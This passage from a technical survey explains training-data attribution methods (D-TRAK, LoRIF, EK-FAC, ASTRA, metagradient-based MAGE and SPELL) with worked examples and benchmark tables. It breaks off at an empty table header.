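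D-TRAK keeps the rest of the formula but computes the features from other functions. One such function is the squared length of the predicted noise, which does not depend on the actual noise. No derivation supports this choice, since training does not minimise that quantity. The table shows the LDS for a model trained on images from two CIFAR-10 classes, with features averaged over 1,000 noise levels. The measured output was the ordinary training loss in every row.

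| Function that supplies the gradients | LDS on held-out images | LDS on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.224 | 0.155 |
| Loss with the theoretical weights for a likelihood bound | 0.132 | 0.058 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise | 0.324 | 0.239 |
| Average entry of the predicted noise | 0.304 | 0.215 |
| Largest absolute entry of the predicted noise | 0.223 | 0.159 |

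The squared length also helped with all ten classes instead of two, raising the LDS on held-out images from 0.136 to 0.206 with 100 noise levels.

Zheng and colleagues then varied the features continuously. Let u be the predicted noise and v the actual noise. The gradient of the training loss is the gradient of u multiplied by 2(u − v), and the gradient of the squared length of u is the gradient of u multiplied by 2u. They replaced the multiplier with 2(ηu − (1 − η)v) for values of η between 0 and 1. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to TRAK, and rose towards both ends. At η = 0, the multiplier contains only the actual noise, so the gain does not depend on including the predicted noise in the multiplier.

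They suggest that the alternative functions retain more of the information in the gradient of u, but say that a satisfactory theoretical explanation is difficult. The formula for classifiers may help explain the result. Its features are gradients of the output, and the residual 1 − pᵢ multiplies the score only once, at the end. When the features are loss gradients of a diffusion model, the error u − v is part of every feature, including those that make up the matrix to invert. In a well-trained model, this error is small and varies with the random noise, so it may obscure the similarity between examples, which the reconstruction coefficients depend on.

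## Truncated SVD of the training gradients

Random projection shortens the gradients, but the curvature matrix still has one row and one column for every entry of the projected gradient. *LoRIF* introduces a method of the same name (short for low-rank influence functions) that uses truncated SVD to avoid building this matrix. In this section, the rows of G are projected gradients of the training loss. The scores omit the minus sign, as is common, so a training example with a high score is one that lowers the loss on the query.

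### Why the full inverse does not fit in memory

GPT2-small has 124 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would take up about 62 petabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Attribution methods usually treat each layer separately and set the curvature between layers to zero. The largest layers of GPT2-small have 3,072 × 768 weights, or about 2.4 million, so the matrix for one of them would still take up 22 terabytes.

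LoRIF builds on LoGRA (Choe et al., 2024), which projects each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix. At each token of a training sequence, the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The gradient for the whole sequence is the sum of these products over tokens. LoGRA shortens the input vectors to d₁ entries with one random matrix and the output gradients to d₂ entries with another, then sums their outer products over tokens. The projected gradient is a d₁ × d₂ matrix with D = d₁d₂ entries.

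In one of the largest layers, with d₁ = 384 and d₂ = 96, the two random matrices together hold 1.25 million numbers. A single random matrix that compressed the flattened gradient to the same size would hold 87 billion.

The experiments set d₁ and d₂ by dividing the layer's input and output sizes by a factor f. The numbers above are for f = 8, where D is 36,864 and the curvature matrix takes up 5.4 gigabytes. At f = 4, D is 147,456 and the matrix takes up 87 gigabytes. Inverting it needs even more memory. *LoRIF* puts the practical limit at about 100,000 dimensions per layer. More dimensions are useful because the LDS of LoGRA on GPT2-small rises from 0.214 at f = 16 to 0.312 at f = 8.

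The size of the gradients is a second problem. At f = 8, the projected gradients of the 232,585 training sequences take up 575 GiB. LoGRA takes 211 seconds to score them all for a batch of queries, and it spends 96% of that time loading gradients from disk.

### Compressing each gradient

LoRIF projects each gradient as LoGRA does and then approximates the resulting d₁ × d₂ matrix by a matrix of rank c. For c = 1, it finds a vector u with d₁ entries and a vector v with d₂ entries such that uvᵀ is close to the projected gradient. In general, LoRIF stores c(d₁ + d₂) numbers per layer instead of d₁d₂. For the largest layers at f = 4 and c = 1, that is 960 numbers instead of 147,456.

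LoRIF finds the vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose until the strongest direction dominates. Eight rounds were enough for c = 1. The approximation loses information, since the sum over 512 tokens can have a rank far above 1. It relies on the earlier observation that a few directions often capture most of a layer's gradient.

Raising either the rank c or the projected size D takes more storage. Quadrupling c quadruples the storage, while quadrupling D only doubles it because d₁ and d₂ each double. In tests on GPT2-small, quadrupling D also raised the LDS more than quadrupling c did. The paper therefore recommends c = 1 with D as large as possible.

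### Randomised SVD

The next step is to find the r strongest directions of G in each layer. At f = 4, G has 232,585 rows and 147,456 columns in the largest layers, so an ordinary SVD is out of the question. LoRIF uses randomised SVD, which Halko, Martinsson and Tropp described in a 2011 survey:

1. Draw r + p random vectors with D entries each and multiply G by each of them. The result for each vector is a mixture of the patterns u₁, u₂, … across the training examples. The amount of uⱼ in the mixture is σⱼ times a random number, so strong directions tend to dominate.
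2. Multiply the results by Gᵀ and then by G, and repeat this several times. Each round multiplies the amount of uⱼ by another σⱼ².
3. Replace the r + p results by perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space, and let Q be the matrix with these vectors as columns.
4. Compute the small matrix QᵀG, which has only r + p rows. Take its ordinary SVD and keep the r largest singular values σⱼ and their directions vⱼ.

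LoRIF uses p = 10 extra vectors and three rounds of step 2. After three rounds, the amount of uⱼ is proportional to σⱼ⁷, so halving a direction's singular value divides its amount by 128. More rounds did not improve the scores.

The algorithm uses G only in matrix products, which can be computed a few rows at a time. LoRIF rebuilds each batch of rows from the stored vectors u and v, so G never has to fit in memory. LoRIF keeps the matrix V, whose r columns are the directions vⱼ. With r = 4,096, V takes 2.4 gigabytes for one of the largest layers at f = 4, compared with 87 gigabytes for the full inverse.

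### The Woodbury formula

Let S be the diagonal matrix of the r largest singular values. The truncated curvature matrix with damping is VS²Vᵀ + λI, and the Woodbury formula gives its inverse:

(VS²Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)I − (1/λ²)V(S⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so inverting it is trivial. We can check the formula one direction at a time. Along a kept direction vⱼ, the matrix on the left multiplies a gradient by 1/(σⱼ² + λ), which equals (1 − φⱼ)/λ, where φⱼ = σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ) is the filter factor of damping. Along every other direction, it multiplies by 1/λ. For a query gradient q and a training gradient g, the score is therefore

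(1/λ)[qᵀg − φ₁(v₁ᵀq)(v₁ᵀg) − … − φᵣ(vᵣᵀq)(vᵣᵀg)].

The score is the inner product of the two gradients minus most of what the strongest directions contribute. For example, let λ = 1 and keep a single direction v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) with σ₁² = 9, so that φ₁ = 0.9. For q = (1, 1) and g = (2, 1), the inner product is 3. Their components along v₁ are 1.4 and 2, so the score is 3 − 0.9 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.48. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix directly gives the same answer.

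To answer a query, LoRIF loads the compressed training gradients in batches, computes their components along the kept directions and applies this formula. With c = 1, the inner product of two gradients uvᵀ and u′v′ᵀ is (uᵀu′)(vᵀv′), which needs only the short vectors.

*LoRIF* reports the time saved by each step in a test at f = 8. Storing the gradients at rank 1 reduced the query time from 211 to 11 seconds, and adding an SVD with r = D/16 reduced it to 7 seconds. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from loading less data. The SVD is mainly useful because it makes a larger D possible.

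### Results on GPT2-small

The strongest competitor in the comparison is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which keeps all the parameters and assumes a simpler structure for the curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that EK-FAC treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent, which leads to the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices mentioned in the previous section. The eigenvectors of this product are all the pairings of an eigenvector of the first matrix with one of the second.

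The older K-FAC uses the product of the two eigenvalues for each pairing. EK-FAC instead uses the mean squared size of the gradient along that direction, measured on the data. For each of the largest layers of GPT2-small, the two small matrices have 10 million entries in total, compared with 5.6 trillion for the full curvature matrix. EK-FAC does not store the training gradients, so it must recompute them for every batch of queries.

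The table shows the results for GPT2-small trained on Wikipedia text. The LDS uses 100 random halves of the training set, with five models trained on each.

| Method | f | c | r | LDS | Storage | Time per query batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 8 | – | – | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGRA | 16 | – | – | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoGRA | 8 | – | – | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
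| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 16 | 16,384 | 0.306 | 256 GiB | 166 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| EK-FAC | – | – | – | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

At an LDS of about 0.21, LoRIF needs roughly a ninth of LoGRA's storage and half its time. The advantage shrinks at higher accuracy, where LoRIF's best setting has an LDS 0.03 higher than LoGRA's best and uses slightly less storage, but takes longer per query. Preparation also takes longer, at 6 hours compared with 37 minutes.

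EK-FAC has the highest LDS, so it may be worth its longer running time for a small model and a few queries. LoGRA and plain gradient products use the same projected gradients at f = 8 and differ only in LoGRA's inverse curvature matrix, which raises the LDS more than fivefold.

### Results on larger models

Retraining a model with billions of parameters hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the experiments on larger models replace the LDS with the *tail-patch score*, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each query, the attribution method selects the k training examples with the highest attribution scores. *LoRIF* then trains the finished model for one more step on all k examples together, and the tail-patch score is the resulting increase in the probability of the query's target text. Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each example and averaged the results.

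The tail-patch score measures the effect of training on an example once more, which can differ from the effect of having left it out. It also tests only the highest-ranked examples. On GPT2-small, tail-patch scores increased approximately linearly with LDS across methods and settings, except for a method that compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients. The researchers had no such comparison for the larger models.

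The test may also favour gradient-based methods. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the query's log-probability in proportion to the sum of the inner products between the query gradient and the k training gradients. Plain gradient products should therefore score highest, at least if they use the full gradients. But they scored below LoGRA on Olmo3-7B, perhaps because of the projection or because the training step was too large for this approximation.

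The two larger models are open language models, and the experiments trace their outputs to their fine-tuning data. Olmo3-7B has 7 billion parameters and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and Apertus-70B has 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples. The queries are 1,000 questions with the model's own responses. All LoRIF rows use c = 1.

| Model | Method | f | r | Tail-patch score (%) | Storage | Time per query batch |
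|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Plain gradient product | 128 | – | 0.411 | 1,639 GiB | 781 s |
| Olmo3-7B | LoGRA | 128 | – | 0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| Olmo3-7B | LoRIF | 128 | 256 | 0.495 | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| Olmo3-7B | LoRIF | 16 | 256 | 0.986 | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 512 | – | 0.177 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 256 | 512 | 0.262 | 334 GiB | 223 s |
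| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 64 | 512 | 0.391 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

The two models' scores are not comparable because the extra step used 8 examples for Olmo3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, with different learning rates. On Olmo3-7B, LoRIF with the same projection as LoGRA used a twentieth of the storage and scored slightly lower, but the difference was about as large as the reported uncertainty. With 64 times as many projected dimensions, LoRIF scored almost twice as high as LoGRA and still used less storage.

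These results do not show how much the SVD contributes on large models. At f = 16, the largest layers of Olmo3-7B have 176,128 projected dimensions, and LoRIF corrects the inner product along only 256 of them. Testing a plain gradient product at f = 16 would have shown whether the gain came from the correction or from the larger projection, but the researchers tested it only at f = 128. They did not test the plain product on Apertus-70B, and they ran EK-FAC only on GPT2-small.

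Most of the computation happens before the first query. Computing the gradients and the SVD took about 70 hours for Olmo3-7B and 200 hours for Apertus-70B, and LoGRA took nearly as long. The researchers cut the training examples to 1,024 tokens for the smaller model and 512 for the larger, so text beyond those limits could not affect the scores.

For a query about a group of 2 × 2 matrices, LoGRA's top result on Olmo3-7B was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password. LoRIF's was a problem about a matrix and its transpose. LoRIF's result looks more plausible, but an example can share the query's topic without having influenced the response.

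### Hard and damped truncation

"Truncated SVD" can mean two different operations when we use it to approximate an inverse.

**Hard truncation** gives each kept direction a weight of 1/σⱼ², or 1/(σⱼ² + λ) with damping. It gives the discarded directions a weight of zero, so the parts of the gradients outside the kept directions do not affect the score.

**Damped truncation**, which LoRIF uses, sets the discarded singular values to zero before adding λ. The discarded directions then have weight 1/λ, the largest weight any direction has. The resulting score equals the score from hard truncation with damping, plus 1/λ times the inner product of the parts of q and g outside the kept directions.

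The two operations differ most when r = 0. Hard truncation then gives every example a score of zero, while damped truncation gives the plain gradient product divided by λ.

We can compare them further using the spectrum from the discussion of damping, which has 10 eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.01. A tenth of the mean eigenvalue gives λ = 0.101. Suppose we use each training example as its own query and sum these self-scores over the training set. Direction j contributes its weight times σⱼ² to the total.

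| Method | From the 10 strong directions | From the 990 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full damped inverse | 10 | 89 |
| Hard truncation to r = 10, with damping | 10 | 0 |
| Damped truncation to r = 10 | 10 | 98 |
| Plain gradient product divided by λ | 9,901 | 98 |

With only 10 directions, damped truncation comes close to the full inverse, while hard truncation loses about 90% of the total. The plain gradient product includes the weak directions, but the strong ones far outweigh them, which may be why it did so badly on GPT2-small.

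The Arnoldi method of Schioppa and colleagues (2022) also works with a small number of directions. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian and looks for the dominant eigenvectors in the span of the results. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that may discard low-curvature directions when projecting gradients into a smaller space, which would make it a form of hard truncation.

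### How much of the spectrum LoRIF needs

*LoRIF* tested different values of r on GPT2-small without compressing the individual gradients. The LDS came close to that of the full inverse even with r far below D. This is surprising at first, because the r largest singular values of G account for only a moderate share of the total sum of squares.

Damped truncation replaces the correct weight 1/(σⱼ² + λ) with 1/λ in each discarded direction, which makes it too large by a factor of 1 + σⱼ²/λ. If every discarded σⱼ² is below λ/10, no weight is more than 10% too large. The weights can therefore be accurate even if the discarded eigenvalues together account for a large share of the total, as long as each is small compared with λ. The training gradients also have small components along these directions, with a mean square of σⱼ²/N over the N training examples. If the query gradients' components are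 small there too, errors in the weights change the score even less.

LoRIF's choice of λ makes the condition easier to meet. LoGRA sets λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, following a rule of thumb. LoRIF does not compute all the eigenvalues, so it averages only the largest r + 10. This makes λ larger, and it grows as r falls.

Suppose r = 256. If the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j², the first discarded eigenvalue is only 2.5% of λ. If it is proportional to 1/j, a much slower decay, the first discarded eigenvalue is 1.7 times λ and its weight is 2.7 times too large. With 36,864 dimensions, this slower decay would also make LoRIF's λ 77 times as large as LoGRA's. The curves of LDS against r therefore probably combine the effects of fewer directions and stronger damping, which the experiments do not separate.

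### The ASTRA ablation

Wang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that directions of low curvature are essential for accurate influence scores. Their paper introduces ASTRA, a method for computing (C + λI)⁻¹q, where C is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the averaged training loss. A common way to compute this vector is to start from some vector z and repeat the update

z ← z − α((C + λI)z − q),

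which is gradient descent on a quadratic function and can take thousands of steps. As with early stopping in training, ending it after J steps adds damping of about 1/(αJ), or 0.05 with α = 0.1 and 200 steps.

ASTRA multiplies each update by the damped inverse that EK-FAC provides. If EK-FAC were exact, a single step from zero with α = 1 would give the answer. Further steps correct EK-FAC's errors, and ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings with one trained model and often reached 0.6 when scores were averaged over several models. The largest gain was on a ResNet-9 image classifier, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers, which this network uses.

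To find out which directions the improvement came from, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much it matters. They trained small fully connected networks on 6,144 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They then did the following:

1. Run the plain solver and ASTRA on a query with λ = 0.0001, and save the intermediate results.
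2. Take the eigenvectors of the EK-FAC curvature matrix, since the exact ones are too expensive to compute.
3. Form five nested groups of eigenvectors, with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001.
4. Project each saved result onto each group, which sets every other direction to zero.
5. Compute influence scores from the projected results and measure their LDS. The LDS used 100 random halves of the data, with 50 models trained on each.

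In the paper's curves, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably, and adding each group of weaker directions tended to raise it. The plain solver converged early along the strong directions, but the LDS kept rising as the solver progressed along the weak ones. ASTRA showed the same pattern with a much shorter delay.

Wang and colleagues chose the low damping to make the effect visible. In their main MNIST experiment, λ was 0.0052, which gives a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 a filter factor of only 0.02. At λ = 0.0001, the factor is 0.5. The ablation shows that weak directions can carry useful information, but it probably exaggerates how much they matter at the usual damping.

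### Does the kind of truncation explain the difference?

The ablation uses hard truncation, which removes the weak directions, whereas LoRIF keeps them and gives them the highest weight. LoRIF's success with small r therefore shows that we do not need to know the weak directions' individual eigenvalues, provided that these are small compared with λ. It does not show that the directions themselves are unimportant.

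This accounts for part of the difference, but the position of the cut-off matters too. The table gives the weight of a direction at each threshold tested in the ablation, with λ = 0.0001. The last two columns apply if truncation discards the direction.

| Eigenvalue | Full damped inverse | Hard truncation | Damped truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0 | 10,000 |
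| 0.001 | 909 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 9,091 | 0 | 10,000 |

If we discard everything below 0.1, both kinds of truncation are badly wrong. Damped truncation makes the weight of a direction just below the threshold about a thousand times too large. As the threshold falls below λ, damped truncation approaches the full inverse, but hard truncation still omits directions with large weights. Each of these directions has a small filter factor, but there may be very many of them.

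This account makes the two findings compatible, but neither paper tests it directly. A direct test would need to apply both kinds of truncation to the same network, with the same λ and the same kept directions. The existing experiments also used different models, a language model for LoRIF and small image classifiers for the ablation. In addition, LoRIF's "full rank" is the rank after random projection, which has already mixed the directions and lost some of them, while the ablation starts from all the parameters.

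### Errors in eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Truncation is only one way to get the curvature wrong. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared five curvature matrices on networks small enough to allow the exact Hessian. Each matrix simplifies the one before it:

- the exact Hessian;
- the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the curvature of the network itself;
- the same matrix without the curvature between layers;
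- EK-FAC, which also restricts the eigenvectors within each layer to pairings;
- K-FAC, which has the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC but less accurate eigenvalues.

They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and training time. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 models to compute the LDS. To find the error of an approximate inverse Hessian, they applied the inverse to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the exact Hessian, and measured how far the product was from the original gradient.

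More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The differences were small in networks trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and larger in deep networks. Hong and colleagues then calculated how much each of the four simplifications between the Hessian and K-FAC contributed to the total increase in error and to the total loss of LDS. The ranges below cover eight combinations of depth, width and training time.

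| Simplification | Share of the curvature error | Share of the LDS loss |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting the network's own curvature | 0–9% | 5–72% |
| Omitting curvature between layers | 7–22% | 9–47% |
| Restricting the eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 9–51% | −2–34% |
| Less accurate eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 35–70% | 18–46% |

The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of the curvature error and most of the loss in influence quality to inaccurate eigenvalues. The results support the first claim in most settings but not the second, since the eigenvalues never account for more than 46% of the drop in LDS, which measures influence quality. A small share of the error can cause most of that drop. For example, after 10 epochs, omitting the network's own curvature produced 3.5% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS.

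Correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix errors in the eigenvectors. Hong and colleagues compared the top fifth of the approximate eigenvectors in each layer with those of the layer's unsimplified curvature matrix. The overlap was smaller in deeper networks, and it was the same for EK-FAC and K-FAC because they use the same eigenvectors.

Hong and colleagues applied hard truncation to all five matrices, without damping, giving eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude a weight of zero. They did not vary this cut-off and say they do not know how sensitive the results are to it. If the ASTRA ablation result holds here, the discarded directions may have carried information, and each matrix would have lost a different set of them.

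Like EK-FAC, LoRIF and LoGRA omit the curvature between layers, which is a source of error. Within a layer, they estimate the directions from the gradients, without EK-FAC's assumption of independence. EK-FAC still had a higher LDS on GPT2-small, which suggests that projecting and compressing the gradients reduced accuracy more in that test than EK-FAC's simplified eigenvectors did.

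## Truncated SVD of the influence scores

Truncated SVD can also compress the influence scores. The *influence matrix* Y has one row per query and one column per training example. Each entry is the slope of the query's measured output with respect to the training example's weight. The methods so far estimate these slopes from gradients of the finished model. Differentiating through the whole training run gives a row exactly, but takes so much computation that we may only be able to compute a few rows.

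### Metagradients

A *metagradient* is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) uses metagradients to choose training data and learning rates. When the choice is the list of example weights, the metagradient is one row of Y. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses this row as a linear surrogate. Its scores are for one particular model, with all training randomness fixed.

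The forward recursion for unrolled differentiation needs a separate vector for each training example. If we apply the chain rule backwards, we need only one vector per query. For stochastic gradient descent with step size η, let Δ_T be the gradient of the query's output at the final parameters. We then go back through the training steps, from the last to the first, and do two things at each step t:

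1. Add −ηgᵢ(θₜ)ᵀΔₜ₊₁ to the score of every example i in that step's batch.
2. Compute Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at θₜ.

Here Δₜ is the gradient of the final output with respect to the parameters after t steps.

For example, the four-label model from the first section has labels 1, 3, 5 and 11. Two steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1 on half the squared error move θ from 0 to 2 and then to 3.2. If we work backwards through the steps, the second adds 0.9 to the score of label 11 and the first adds 0.66, for a total of 1.56. Removing this label and repeating the two steps lowers the output by 1.67. Labels 1, 3 and 5 score −0.04, 0.28 and 0.6. The scores at convergence (−1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5) would therefore be wrong for the model after two steps.

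The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. It splits the run into m segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment the same way. For T steps, it stores about m log_m T states and runs the training 1 + log_m T times. With 1,000 steps and m = 10, that is about 30 states and four training runs.

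Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that in practice each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. The exact rows for 500 queries would therefore take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

Metagradients are useful only if the output changes smoothly with the weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite or unhelpful metagradients. To find smoother routines, they trained each candidate three times, with no change to the data, a small change and twice that change. They then checked whether the parameters kept moving in the same direction. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, wider layers, smaller final outputs and an earlier normalisation step all helped, though accuracy fell slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler remedy, training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The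 scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

### Measuring a mix of queries

By the chain rule, the influence matrix is a product of two matrices:

Y = VᵀJ.

The columns of V are the query gradients at the final parameters. J has one column per training example, which holds the rate at which the final parameters change with that example's weight. A backward pass takes a vector v and returns vᵀJ, which is a query's row of influence scores when v is that query's gradient. Because the result is linear in v, a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of rows. A single pass is therefore enough to compute how the training data affect the average loss on 500 queries.

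Estimating each row separately with fewer passes than queries is harder. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measure B mixes and approximate every row of Y by its projection onto the span of these mixes. To project a row, we need its inner product with each measured mix u, even though the row itself is unknown. For query q, this is v_qᵀ(Juᵀ), where Juᵀ is the same for all queries and we can compute it with one forward pass through training. Each mix therefore takes one backward and one forward pass, but the budget B counts only the backward passes.

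Suppose there are four training examples and three queries, with these rows:

- Query 1 has the row (10, −10, 0, 0).
- Query 2 has the row (0, 0, 1, −1).
- Query 3 has the same row as query 2.

A backward pass on the sum of queries 2 and 3 returns the vector (0, 0, 2, −2). The inner products of the three rows with this vector are 0, 4 and 4. Dividing these by the vector's squared length, 8, gives the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The projection reproduces the rows of queries 2 and 3 exactly and sets the row of query 1 to zero.

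### The smallest total squared error

Let Π be the projection onto a span of B dimensions. Each row splits into its projection and a perpendicular remainder, so by Pythagoras the total squared error is

‖Y − YΠ‖² = ‖Y‖² − ‖YΠ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Minimising the error therefore means maximising ‖YΠ‖², the *captured energy*.

Let σⱼ and vⱼ be the singular values of Y and the matching directions across the training examples. The captured energy is

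‖YΠ‖² = c₁σ₁² + c₂σ₂² + …,

where cⱼ is the squared length of the projection of vⱼ onto the span. Each cⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most B. The largest possible total is σ₁² + … + σ_B², which we get by giving the B largest singular values a coefficient of 1 and all the others 0. The span of v₁, …, v_B does this, and projecting onto it gives the truncated SVD. No other matrix of rank B has a smaller error, because its rows also lie in a span of at most B dimensions, and the projection is the closest approximation within that span.

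In the example, the total energy is 204, and query 1 accounts for 200 of it. With one direction, truncated SVD keeps (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, which leaves an error of 4 but sets the scores for queries 2 and 3 to zero. Keeping the mix of queries 2 and 3 instead leaves an error of 200 but reproduces the scores for both of those queries exactly.

### Why predicting retraining calls for rows of equal length

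The LDS gives every query the same weight, however large its scores are. Chen and colleagues relate it to the projection in four steps:

1. Replace the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation.
2. Replace the true change after retraining with the change that the exact row of Y predicts.
3. Replace the correlation across random subsets with the correlation between the entries of the estimated and exact rows. For subsets of a fixed size, the two are equal, because every pair of examples is equally likely to be removed together.
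4. Ignore the average entry of each row, which is close to zero in their experiments. The correlation then becomes the cosine of the angle between the two rows.

For a projected row, this cosine is the length of the projection divided by the length of the row. If we scale each row of Y by dividing it by its length, the captured energy of the scaled matrix is the sum of the squared cosines over all queries. By the argument above, truncated SVD of the scaled matrix maximises this sum.

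In the example, scaling gives query 1 an energy of 1 and queries 2 and 3 a combined energy of 2, so truncation now keeps the direction that queries 2 and 3 share. The result is optimal for squared cosines, not for the average LDS. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an optimal set of measurements exists for the LDS.

### MAGE and SPELL

Finding the best mixes would require Y, the matrix we are trying to estimate. Chen and colleagues instead use VᵀV, the table of inner products between query gradients, which needs only the finished model. This is a reasonable substitute if J roughly preserves those inner products. MAGE (Metagradient Approximation by Gram Eigendirections), their method for reconstructing Y, works as follows:

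1. Compute the query gradients and the eigenvectors of VᵀV, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.
2. Use the entries of the next eigenvector as the weights of a mix of queries.
3. Run a backward pass on this mix.
4. Run a forward pass on the result to find its inner product with every row of Y.
5. Add the new direction to the span and update the projection of every row.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

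SPELL (SPherical Estimation for the Linear datamodeling score at Low budgets) aims for the truncated SVD of the scaled rows and chooses the mix differently. The row lengths are unknown, so SPELL estimates each one by the length of the row's current projection. A row whose length is badly underestimated would dominate the next mix, so SPELL raises the smallest estimates to the tenth percentile. It then removes the parts of the query gradients that earlier passes have measured, scales the table of inner products by the estimated lengths, and derives the next mix from the scaled table's leading eigenvector. Because the first estimates are unreliable, SPELL used MAGE's method for the first ten rounds in the tests with 50 and 100 passes.

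### Tests with 50 and 100 passes

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on two models. The first was a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each query was the model's loss on a test image. The second was a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each query was the model's loss on the single token after a held-out passage, and they scored only the fine-tuning data.

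They computed the exact matrix for comparison, using one backward pass per query. For the LDS, they trained 300 models, each on a random 99% of the examples, and kept all other randomness fixed. These conditions favour a linear surrogate, so the values are not comparable with LDS values from models trained on random halves of the data.

The table shows the results for 500 queries. The relative error is ‖Y − Ŷ‖/‖Y‖, where Ŷ is the estimate. The methods in the last two rows require the exact matrix, so they are useful only for comparison.

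| Method | CIFAR-10 relative error, 50 passes | CIFAR-10 LDS, 50 passes | CIFAR-10 LDS, 100 passes | TinyStories LDS, 50 passes | TinyStories LDS, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random mixes | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Principal components of the query gradients | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
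| One query per pass | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Truncated SVD of Y | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Truncated SVD of the scaled rows | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

With 50 passes on CIFAR-10, truncated SVD has the smallest possible error, but random mixes have a slightly higher LDS. SPELL has almost twice the error of truncated SVD, but its LDS is 0.34, compared with 0.23 for truncated SVD. Scaling the rows before the SVD raises the LDS to 0.39, so SPELL achieves most of that gain without access to Y.

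Comparing MAGE with principal components shows why the forward passes matter. The principal components method measures the same span as MAGE but takes each row's coefficients from the query gradients, without forward passes. Its error is only slightly larger than MAGE's, but its LDS is much lower.

SPELL needs fewer passes than computing the exact matrix, but it is considerably less accurate. The exact matrix has an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories. SPELL reaches less than 40% of that LDS with a tenth of the passes and about half with a fifth. When the subsets lacked 5% of the data, SPELL's LDS with 50 passes fell to 0.27 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 0.39 on TinyStories.

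The queries also have fairly little in common. Measuring 50 of the 500 queries one at a time gives exact rows for those 50, which alone adds about 0.09 to the average LDS on CIFAR-10. The average over all 500 is 0.22, so the other 450 average only about 0.15.

### A few queries with large scores

The rows of Y differ greatly in length. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the longest row was more than 100 million times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of the rows held 99.2% of the total energy. Among 600 TinyStories queries, the longest quarter held 77%. For a classifier, the loss gradient nearly vanishes when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1, which probably explains much of the spread.

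The total squared error therefore depends almost entirely on the queries with large scores. The next table groups the 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries by row length, with 500 passes. For each group, it shows the average error of the rows, with each row's error measured relative to its length.

| Queries | MAGE error | SPELL error | MAGE LDS | SPELL LDS | Exact LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
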